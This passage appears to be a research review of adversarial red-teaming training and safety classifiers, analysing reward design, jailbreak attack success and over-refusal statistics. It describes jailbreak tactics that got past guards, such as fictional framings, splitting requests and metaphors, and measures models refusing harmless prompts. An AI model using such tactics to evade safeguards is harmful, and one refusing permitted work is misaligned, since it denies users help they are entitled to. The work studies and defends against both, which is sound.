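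The same formula applies to harmless prompts. A harmless prompt has no effect on training while the model answers it every time, but if the model starts refusing it one time in ten, the mean absolute advantage rises to 0.6. Harmless prompts can therefore counteract over-refusal only when it starts to appear, provided that the training set contains the kind of prompt the model is starting to refuse. They no longer help if the model refuses them every time.

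Self-RedTeam samples one response per prompt and compares it with the rest of the batch instead of with a group of responses to the same prompt, which gives hard prompts much more weight. If the defender passes 80% of a batch, each failure has an advantage of −2 and each pass has one of 0.5, ignoring a small penalty for moving away from the starting model. Prompts that the defender always fails now have the largest effect, but training on them only makes the bad responses less probable and gives no example of a better one.

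### Rewards for refusing and for answering

Liu and colleagues prove that, in an idealised version of their game, the defender responds safely to every prompt when neither player can do better by changing strategy. The proof relies on refusal always counting as safe, so a model that refuses everything also meets the guarantee. Any protection against over-refusal has to come from the details of the reward.

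In Self-RedTeam, the defender gains a fixed amount for a harmless response and loses the same amount for a harmful one. It gains a second amount for refusing a harmful prompt or answering a harmless one, and loses that amount for doing the reverse. The attacker's reward is the opposite on both counts, so it can also earn reward by getting the defender to refuse a harmless prompt. Half of the 26,000 starting requests are harmless, and the attacker rewrites half of each kind. It therefore produces both jailbreaks and harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks.

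*MAGIC* has the same two rewards, with an attacker that rewrites every request. Self-RedTeam judges a refusal by the rewritten prompt and rewards the attacker for preserving the original intent, whereas *MAGIC* judges it by the original request and has no reward for preserving intent. This is a possible flaw, because if the attacker turns a harmful request into a harmless one, the defender still earns a reward for refusing. This could well happen, since in a run by Liu and colleagues against a fixed defender, the share of rewrites that kept their original intent fell to about 60% even with the intent reward.

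Bullwinkel and colleagues' method, AdvGRPO, confines the attacker to harmful requests. The other half of each batch consists of plain harmless prompts, on which the defender's reward is relevance times detail, so a refusal scores close to zero. On harmful prompts the reward is

1 − a(c + d)/200

where a judge scores relevance a, harm c and detail d from 0 to 10. A refusal earns about 1. A response that stays on the topic in full detail without any harm has a = 10, c = 0 and d = 10, and earns only 0.5. The reward thus favours refusing over a careful, safe answer.

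The next table gives percentages before and after training. Attack success is measured on WildJailbreak, and d′ combines it with refusals of WildJailbreak's benign prompts that resemble jailbreaks. The Self-RedTeam versions were also trained on ordinary helpful answers from the starting model.

| Method and defender | Attack success | Jailbreak-shaped benign refused | XSTest benign refused | d′ |
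|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam, Qwen2.5 7B | 86.4, 48.9 | 0.8, 2.1 | 5.2, 4.0 | 1.3, 2.1 |
| Self-RedTeam, Llama 3.1 8B | 67.5, 21.4 | 1.6, 6.4 | 7.6, 5.1 | 1.7, 2.3 |
| MAGIC, Qwen2.5 7B | 70.1, 19.8 | 0.8, 3.2 | 6.0, 5.5 | 1.9, 2.7 |
| MAGIC, Llama 3.1 8B | 65.9, 14.7 | 0.8, 3.2 | 9.2, 6.8 | 2.0, 2.9 |
| AdvGRPO, Qwen2.5 7B, 7B attacker | 85.9, 31.7 | 0.8, 4.4 | 4.4, 4.4 | 1.3, 2.2 |
| AdvGRPO, Qwen2.5 7B, 14B attacker | 85.9, 21.2 | 0.8, 11.2 | 4.4, 6.4 | 1.3, 2.0 |

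Every defender became stricter, but each also seems to have become better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones. In Gupta and colleagues' supervised runs with benign prompts mixed in, d′ fell or barely changed. The starting d′ values in this table are imprecise because they are based on a handful of refusals, and its Llama and Qwen models began with far fewer refusals than Gupta and colleagues' Llamas. Still, attack success fell by 37 to 65 points while refusals of benign prompts that resemble jailbreaks rose by 1 to 10 points, a much better trade-off than in the supervised runs.

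The table doesn't show whether the attacker should rewrite harmless prompts as well. *MAGIC*'s Qwen model refuses far fewer harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks than the AdvGRPO model with similar attack success. But *MAGIC* used a different judge, which also scored the untrained model as safer, and d′ improved by about the same amount for both models.

### Harder prompts

Liu and colleagues also trained defenders with the same reward on plain requests that no attacker had rewritten. The table compares these defenders with those trained by self-play, both without the additional helpful answers. Each cell gives the figure for plain requests, then for self-play. The last model is a Llama 3.1 8B that other developers modified to remove refusals.

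| Model | Attack success | Jailbreak-shaped benign refused | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 68.1, 51.0 | 3.5, 5.2 | 1.3, 1.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 59.4, 31.8 | 1.5, 6.0 | 1.9, 2.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 51.4, 27.2 | 1.7, 4.5 | 2.1, 2.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34.5, 14.0 | 4.8, 14.8 | 2.1, 2.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, refusals removed | 69.5, 53.6 | 5.6, 8.2 | 1.1, 1.3 |

On all five models, self-play lowered attack success and raised over-refusal. Most of this looks like greater strictness. If the Llama model trained on plain requests were strict enough to bring attack success down to 14.0%, it would refuse about 16% of the jailbreak-shaped benign prompts, close to the 14.8% that self-play produced. The changes in d′ were all small increases, so the harder prompts don't appear to have damaged discrimination. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of hardness, because only self-play exposed the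 defender to jailbreak-like prompts.

AdvGRPO's comparison of two attackers comes closer to isolating the effect of attacker strength. Replacing the 7B attacker with the 14B one cut attack success by 10 points and raised refusal of harmless prompts that resemble jailbreaks from 4.4% to 11.2%. A stricter threshold alone would have raised refusal to about 8%. The remaining 3 points could be chance, since Bullwinkel and colleagues ran each version once and the percentages are consistent with a test of about 250 prompts. The larger model may also write different kinds of attacks, not only stronger ones.

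Wen and colleagues varied the attacker while keeping the defender, Qwen2.5 7B, the same.

| Training | Attack success | Jailbreak-shaped benign refused | XSTest benign refused | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1 | 0.8 | 6.0 | 1.9 |
| No attacker | 12.7 | 50.4 | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| Prepared attacker, frozen | 12.7 | 8.4 | 18.8 | 2.5 |
| Attacker without preparation | 8.0 | 12.4 | 11.2 | 2.6 |
| Prepared attacker that adapts | 19.8 | 3.2 | 5.5 | 2.7 |

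Surprisingly, more attacks succeeded against the defender whose attacker kept adapting than against the one whose attacker was frozen. But adaptation reduced refusals of harmless prompts, particularly on XSTest, where they fell from 18.8% to 5.5%. A plausible reason is that a frozen attacker keeps producing the same style of prompt, so the defender learns to refuse that style, while an adapting attacker also searches for harmless prompts that the defender wrongly refuses because of their style. The three values of d′ with an attacker are too close to show a difference in discrimination on WildJailbreak.

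### More varied prompts

An attacker can also produce repetitive attacks. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed defender, 86% of its prompts relied on one tactic, wrapping the request in a detailed context. With self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30%. *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that training against several defenders at once made attacks more diverse than training against one. When Bullwinkel and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed model, it settled on thriller and crime fiction. Adding a bonus for less predictable wording made the settings somewhat more varied but cut attack success by about 10 points. They report that attacks also tended to become less varied when the defender was learning too.

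An attacker that produces a narrow range of attacks should increase over-refusal. If nearly every jailbreak in training is a thriller, the model can learn to refuse thrillers in general, and plain harmless prompts won't correct this because they aren't thrillers. AdvGRPO combines a narrow range of attacks with plain harmless prompts, which may explain why refusals rose so much with its stronger attacker.

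The only controlled comparison of attack sources measures safety but not over-refusal. In *CHASE*, Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on prompts from an attacker that had learned without any templates, then repeated the training with prompts from one existing attack method. They scored how specific and convincing the harmful answers were. Across five kinds of attack, this score fell by 43.2% with the learned attacker and 28.6% with the existing method. The variety of the learned attacker's prompts is a likely cause of the difference, though those prompts may also have been harder for this particular model. Testing both trained models on harmless fiction would show whether the broader protection came with more or fewer false refusals.

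### Taking away the harmless side

None of these methods has a published run that removes only the harmless prompts, but *CHASE* shows what can happen without them. Its reinforcement learning used about 800 plain harmful requests and 800 rewrites that had got past the model. The reward was 0 for complying and 0.55 to 1 for refusing, depending on the quality of the refusal. Markasserithodi and colleagues left out harmless prompts because the model already answered them well, so they would produce almost no gradient. That is true at the start of training, but without those prompts the model loses no reward if it later begins refusing harmless requests.

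As expected from the advantage formula, reinforcement learning worked poorly on the hardest prompts, the rewrites. The model complied in nearly every rollout, so most groups had no refusals to compare with the compliant responses, and after training it refused only 48% of the rewrites. Markasserithodi and colleagues therefore sampled many more responses and used the best refusals for supervised fine-tuning. Where the model never refused, another model wrote the refusal. This put the hardest prompts back into training, with only ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset to balance them.

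The trained model refused none of 100 ordinary Alpaca prompts but 55.6% of XSTest's harmless questions, compared with the 8% or 9% that Liu and colleagues and Wen and colleagues measured for the same starting model. It answered 96% of questions about the privacy of public figures but 8% of those about safe contexts such as violence in games. Markasserithodi and colleagues defend this as a targeted trade-off, because jailbreaks mostly use fictional framings. But XSTest's questions contain no jailbreaks, so refusing them prevents very little harm.

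*Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026) also gives its best safety score to a refusal or a safe redirection. Used alone, a rule like this would give the best score to a model that refused everything.

The run without an attacker in *MAGIC* is harder to interpret. Wen and colleagues describe it as reinforcement learning on plain harmful prompts, and it left the model refusing half of the jailbreak-shaped benign prompts. It also cut refusals on XSTest almost to zero. Training on harmful prompts alone would be unlikely to do that, so plain harmless prompts may have remained in the data. If so, the run shows that training on plain harmless prompts doesn't prevent refusals of jailbreak-shaped ones. Liu and colleagues' run on plain requests of both kinds is evidence against this, since the same Qwen model then refused only 1.5% of the jailbreak-shaped benign prompts, but it also stopped far fewer attacks.

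Penalizing refusals doesn't always prevent over-refusal, even when the attacker also writes harmless prompts. In a version of Self-RedTeam without private reasoning, Llama 3.1 8B refused 47.2% of jailbreak-shaped benign prompts, compared with 14.8% with reasoning. Attack success was also lower without reasoning (2.4% compared with 14.0%), and d′ was nearly the same (2.05 without reasoning and 2.13 with it), so the model had mainly become stricter. This didn't show up on XSTest, where the model refused only 1.5% of the harmless questions. Penalizing both kinds of error evidently doesn't guarantee a sensible balance between them, and that balance can depend on an apparently unrelated choice, such as whether the model reasons privately.

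The best evidence for the reward itself comes from a study with no attacker. In *The Alignment Waltz*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B on a fixed set of WildJailbreak attacks and borderline harmless prompts from OR-Bench. A response earned 1 if it was safe and didn't refuse a harmless request, and 0 otherwise. Their full method, WaltzRL, adds a second model that comments on the first model's draft and earns a reward when the revision is better than the draft. Attack success in the table is the average of three tests, and the other columns give refusals of harmless prompts.

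| Training | Attack success | Hard OR-Bench refused | FORTRESS benign refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.5 | 45.3 | 6.0 |
| One model, same reward | 12.2 | 11.9 | 5.2 |
| WaltzRL | 3.7 | 9.9 | 5.4 |

Training one model with this reward, without an attacker that adapts, more than halved attack success and removed most of the over-refusal on OR-Bench. Adding the second model mostly improved safety. However, the training prompts came from the same collection as the OR-Bench test, and refusals hardly changed on FORTRESS, which supplied no training data. Zhang and colleagues also didn't test benign prompts that look like jailbreaks, which rewriting harmless requests is meant to stop the model from refusing.

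Their results don't separate the effect of the penalty from the effect of the prompts that trigger it. The two can't be fully separated, because a penalty for refusing harmless requests has no effect on a model that already answers every harmless prompt in its training set. To find out what an attacker adds, researchers could run *MAGIC* three times with the same reward: once with plain harmless requests, once with a fixed set of harmless requests that resemble jailbreaks, and once with the attacker rewriting the harmless requests, as it does now.

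## Safety classifiers trained on hard cases of both kinds

Strictness and discrimination are easier to tell apart in a safety classifier, a separate model that flags harmful prompts or responses. Unlike a chat model, it gives every prompt a visible score, and its developer can change the blocking threshold after training.

### Comparing classifiers at equal false-positive rates

A classifier's over-refusal rate is its false-positive rate, the share of harmless prompts it flags. To compare two training sets, researchers can train a classifier on each, set the thresholds so that both flag the same share of harmless prompts, and count the attacks each one catches. If one training set only made its classifier stricter, both classifiers will catch the same number. If one catches more, it is better at telling attacks from harmless prompts. Gupta and colleagues could not compare their mixed training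 sets this way because their chat models had no threshold to adjust.

The method depends on which harmless prompts set the threshold. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the ten highest-scoring conversations in a sample of 10,000 harmless ones determine the threshold. Two classifiers with the same false-positive rate on one kind of prompt can have different rates on another. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) set several classifiers to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. One of them, a linear probe that reads the chat model's internal activity, stopped almost as many attacks as a separate language model did, but it flagged harmless scientific requests more often.

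### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version of Anthropic's system. Its developers write a constitution, a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. It permits explaining high-school chemistry, for example, and forbids purifying restricted chemicals. A model without safety training then writes prompts and answers for both lists, and other programs translate, paraphrase or wrap them in known jailbreaks. One classifier checks the user's prompt, and another checks the response as the chat model generates it and can stop it partway.

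The prototype was meant to stop universal jailbreaks, which get detailed answers to most harmful questions in a field. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it and estimates that they spent more than 3,000 hours. No jailbreak they reported got answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. But the prototype refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, because its developers put robustness first in both the design and the thresholds.

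An improved version of the prototype with the same constitution refused about 1.74% of traffic and stopped the recorded attacks at least as well as the prototype. A looser threshold alone would have let more attacks through, so the new classifiers are probably better at telling attacks from harmless traffic. The comparison favored them, though, because the attackers had targeted the prototype. Both versions were trained on jailbreaks written by another model, so training on such data doesn't always cause heavy over-refusal.

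Sharma and colleagues then trained classifiers on a narrower constitution about chemical weapons. In a sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, the classifiers added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate, or about 19 conversations. On attacks whose methods did not appear in training, the success rate fell from 86% to below 5%. The researchers chose the thresholds that caught the most attacks within three limits on false positives. The system could refuse at most 5% of single-turn WildChat prompts, and it could add at most 0.5 points to the refusal rate on longer WildChat conversations and 5 points on OR-Bench.

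Anthropic made several changes at once after the prototype, including more harmless categories, more training data and new thresholds, but one experiment isolates the effect of the harmless data. When Sharma and colleagues removed the synthetic harmless prompts but kept a general pool of harmless text, the classifiers caught far fewer attacks; including the synthetic prompts improved robustness by more than 40%. The benefit appears as better safety because the thresholds already limit false positives. A classifier that can't tell a chemistry lesson from a weapons recipe has to let both through to stay within the limit.

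Harmless prompts helped even when they didn't resemble the harmful ones. Sharma and colleagues divided the harmless set into harmless chemistry, harmless prompts on other subjects, and prompts that were harmful but unrelated to chemical weapons, such as requests for a fake ID. Removing any of these groups hurt performance, and no group mattered most for both classifiers. The harmful data stayed the same throughout, so these results only cover changes to the harmless data.

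In preliminary work, the researchers also mined hard examples on the harmless side by finding harmless categories that one version refused too often. They added these categories to the constitution and retrained, which reduced false positives. But harmless examples can be too hard. The researchers trained the chemical-weapons classifiers without any data from automated attacks, because the supposedly benign prompts in that data were so close to the forbidden categories that they made the labels noisy.

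### Refusal rates in the 2026 version

Attackers later got past the first design by splitting a harmful request into pieces or having the model answer in metaphors, so Cunningham and colleagues built an exchange classifier, which evaluates each response together with its prompt. To save computation, they then put a lighter-weight classifier in front of it. In the production version, this first classifier is a linear probe that screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a language-model classifier. The system combines both scores to decide whether to block the exchange.

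The table compares these systems with Anthropic's rebuilt version of the older design. A serious jailbreak is an attack that gets the model to answer more than five of eight test questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Real traffic refused | Serious jailbreaks found | Attack attempts | Found per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, rebuilt | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 |
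| Exchange classifier | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 |
| Two stages | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 |
| Production version | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 |

Cunningham and colleagues contrast the production version's 0.05% with the earlier paper's 0.38%. Most of that drop doesn't come from the new design, since the rebuilt older design refused only 0.073%. The threshold is a likelier reason, because they set the rebuilt system to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, while the earlier paper allowed 5% on single-turn prompts. The constitutions also differed.

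The small differences in the table mean little because the systems guarded different chat models at different times. The safety gain is also uncertain. If the production version were only as robust as the older design, there would still have been about a 15% chance of seeing at most one serious jailbreak.

A very sensitive classifier can avoid causing over-refusal if its flags only send exchanges to a second classifier. In this two-stage system, the probe flags about 5.5% of traffic, but roughly one in 110 flagged exchanges ends in a refusal.

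### Giving more weight to particular tokens

A classifier that monitors a response as it is generated has to score every token, but its training labels apply to whole exchanges. Suppose two conversations open with the same harmless chemistry question, and one later turns to weapons. Trained with an ordinary loss at every token, the classifier learns to give the shared opening a 50% probability of being harmful.

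Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by multiplying the loss at each token t by

wₜ = exp(zₜ / τ) / Σₛ exp(zₛ / τ)

This is a softmax over all tokens s in the exchange, with the temperature τ set to 1. Here zₜ is the probe's score before conversion to a probability, averaged over the last 16 tokens.

In an exchange of three tokens with scores of −3, −3 and 4, the weights are about 0.001, 0.001 and 0.998. If the exchange is harmful, the unweighted average loss is 2.04, nearly all of it from the first two tokens, where the probe's low scores are correct because nothing harmful has appeared yet. The weighted loss is 0.02. If the exchange is harmless, the one false alarm produces a weighted loss of 4.01, about three times the unweighted average of 1.37.

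The rule therefore puts the weight on the hardest token in a harmless exchange, where the highest score is the worst mistake, and on the easiest token in a harmful exchange, where the highest score is the most clearly correct. This concentrates training on hard cases only for harmless exchanges, whereas a developer who mines only successful jailbreaks concentrates it on hard cases only for harmful ones.

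Cunningham and colleagues tested the weights on about 7,000 recorded attack exchanges, with every probe set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. The probe with neither the weights nor the averaging over 16 tokens let the most attacks through. Adding either one lowered the attack success rate, and using both lowered it the most, to about 1.4%. Since the false-positive rate was fixed, the improvement didn't come just from stricter probes. The weights shift emphasis only within an exchange, so the test doesn't show whether some attacks should get more weight than others.

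The first version's output classifier was trained with a cruder rule that had a similar purpose. As training went on, the rule gradually replaced the score at each token with the highest score so far. By the end, a false alarm at token 10 of a 500-token response also counted as an error at every later token. This matches what users experience, since they never see the rest of a response once the classifier blocks it. The newer weights worked better than this rule for probes.

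### Matched harmless prompts in HaloGuard

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report from the company Astroware AI, describes two open classifiers of 0.8 and 4 billion parameters that read only the user's prompt. Its constitution has 2,940 subcategories and covers far more than weapons. Every harmful subcategory has a harmless counterpart on the same topic with much of the same vocabulary. For example, a prompt about choosing an accelerant for arson might have a counterpart about how investigators detect accelerants after a fire. Of the 1.26 million prompts in the dataset, 35% are harmful, 48% are harmless but close to a harmful topic, and 17% are general harmless prompts.

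Astroware also put the same wrappers, such as role-plays and claims of authority, around both harmful and harmless prompts, so that a wrapper alone does not indicate the label. This gives the classifier its own harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks.

The harmful and harmless prompts in each pair differ in tone as well as purpose, because each harmless prompt takes one of nine legitimate angles, such as law, history or journalism. A classifier could therefore learn to treat a scholarly tone as a sign of safety. Some harmful training prompts have an educational pretext, which should partly prevent this.

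Averaged over seven tests, the smaller classifier flagged 4.3% of harmless prompts and missed 9.5% of harmful ones. For the larger one, *HaloGuard 1.0* reports two inconsistent pairs of figures, 4.7% and 7.7% in one place and 3.5% and 9.6% in another. Both pairs give a d′ of about 3.1, so they appear to come from one classifier at two thresholds. The smaller classifier's d′ is about 3.0, which suggests that five times as many parameters hardly improved discrimination. The tests may be somewhat easy for both classifiers, because Astroware modeled its own prompts on ones from the training portions of four of the seven collections.

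Astroware reports no run without the matched prompts, so it is unknown how much they reduce false positives. The closest evidence comes from an early version, for which the developers mistakenly translated only the harmful prompts into other languages. Because these translations had no harmless counterparts, the classifier learned to treat another innocent feature, non-Latin script, as a sign of harm. It was almost certain that the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" was unsafe.

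Translating both sides helped in some languages but not others. The smaller classifier flagged 68.5% of harmless prompts in the Indic group of languages and 62.7% in the Southeast Asian group, compared with 22.1% in English on the same test. The averages in the report match PolyGuardPrompts, a 17-language test in which Hindi is the only Indic language and Thai the only Southeast Asian one. The English rate is far above 4.3%, probably because of a stricter threshold, since the classifier missed only 0.3% of harmful English prompts. A stricter threshold can't explain the gap between languages, because the implied d′, which measures how well the classifier separates harmful from harmless prompts at any threshold, is about 3.5 for English and 1.1 and 1.0 for the other two groups.

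*HaloGuard 1.0* attributes its many false positives in Indic languages to a shortage of harmful examples. Its own figures don't support this, because three other language groups had a smaller share of harmful examples and far fewer false positives. The Indic data also had the largest share of closely matched harmless prompts of any group, so even a large share of such prompts evidently doesn't ensure that a classifier can reliably tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. Poor translations are one possible reason for the false positives.

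### Who did the refusing

A refusal can come from a safety classifier (a guard) or from the chat model behind it, as with Anthropic's current models. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) separates the two for harmful prompts. When a guard blocks a prompt, a fixed message replaces the model's response, so researchers can count the guard's blocks and the model's refusals separately.

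The researchers ran WildGuard in front of two open models. WildGuard produced none of the refusals when the harmful request was a picture of text, which it couldn't read, and 41–45% of them when the request was disguised text. Its share rose to 99% when the researchers gave it the undisguised request, which no real attacker would supply. A low attack success rate for the whole system is therefore weak evidence of how well the classifier works.

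The same counting method applies to over-refusal. On 1,000 chemistry conversations from WildChat, Claude refused 3.6%, and the classifiers that Sharma and colleagues trained blocked another 3.4%. When both would refuse a prompt, Sharma and colleagues attribute the refusal to the chat model, whereas Zhang and colleagues attribute it to the guard, which acts first. The classifiers' actual false-positive rate on these conversations could therefore be higher than 3.4%.

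### Ordinary traffic and difficult prompts

Zhang and colleagues also ran three guards on two sets of harmless prompts, one from OR-Bench's hard subset and one they describe as ordinary. GuardReasoner-VL can read images, so they tested it on both plain text and pictures of the text. Each figure is the number of prompts the guard blocked out of 100.

| Guard | Harmful | Hard harmless | Ordinary harmless |
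|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 100 | 78 | 13 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 81 | 10 | 1 |
| GuardReasoner-VL, text | 99 | 76 | 14 |
| GuardReasoner-VL, images | 99 | 81 | 11 |

GuardReasoner-VL blocked 76–81% of the hard harmless prompts, several times its rate on the ordinary ones. Zhang and colleagues call the hard set a worst case and warn against treating its block rate as that of a deployed system. Even the ordinary set seems to come from OR-Bench, whose prompts all began as rewrites of harmful requests, so the block rate on real traffic should be lower still.

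Because the guards ran at fixed settings, it is hard to tell which one best separates harmful prompts from harmless ones. Llama Guard 3 blocked far fewer harmless prompts but also missed 19 harmful ones. Under the bell-curve model, if its threshold were strict enough to catch 99% of the harmful prompts, it would block about 57% of the hard harmless ones. That is still better than GuardReasoner-VL's 76%, but the estimate is rough because it depends on a single missed prompt.

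Low false positives on ordinary traffic and high ones on difficult prompts are compatible because the overall rate is an average, and difficult prompts can be rare:

overall rate = (share of hard prompts × rate on hard prompts) + (share of other prompts × rate on other prompts)

Suppose one harmless prompt in 1,000 is hard, and a classifier blocks 76% of the hard ones and 0.024% of the rest. Its overall false-positive rate is 0.1%. Most users never see a refusal, but someone whose work consists of hard prompts is refused 76% of the time.

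Anthropic's chemical-weapons classifiers also wrongly flag some kinds of text much more often than others. They raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on general traffic and 3.4 points on everyday chemistry conversations. They flagged 1.50% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a test of school and university subjects, but 26.05% of those in GPQA, a much harder graduate-level test. Sharma and colleagues found that larger classifiers generally made fewer such mistakes while catching the same share of attacks, so some of the errors may come from small models' limited ability to interpret advanced chemistry.

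Even a very low false-positive rate can mean that most blocks are mistakes. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 is harmful, and a classifier catches every harmful prompt but also blocks 0.1% of harmless ones. Out of 10,000 prompts, it would block the harmful one and about 10 harmless ones. Halving the false-positive rate to 0.05% would still leave about 5 mistaken blocks. On the same mix of prompts, the prototype's 44% refusal rate would have meant about 4,400 mistaken blocks for each harmful prompt.
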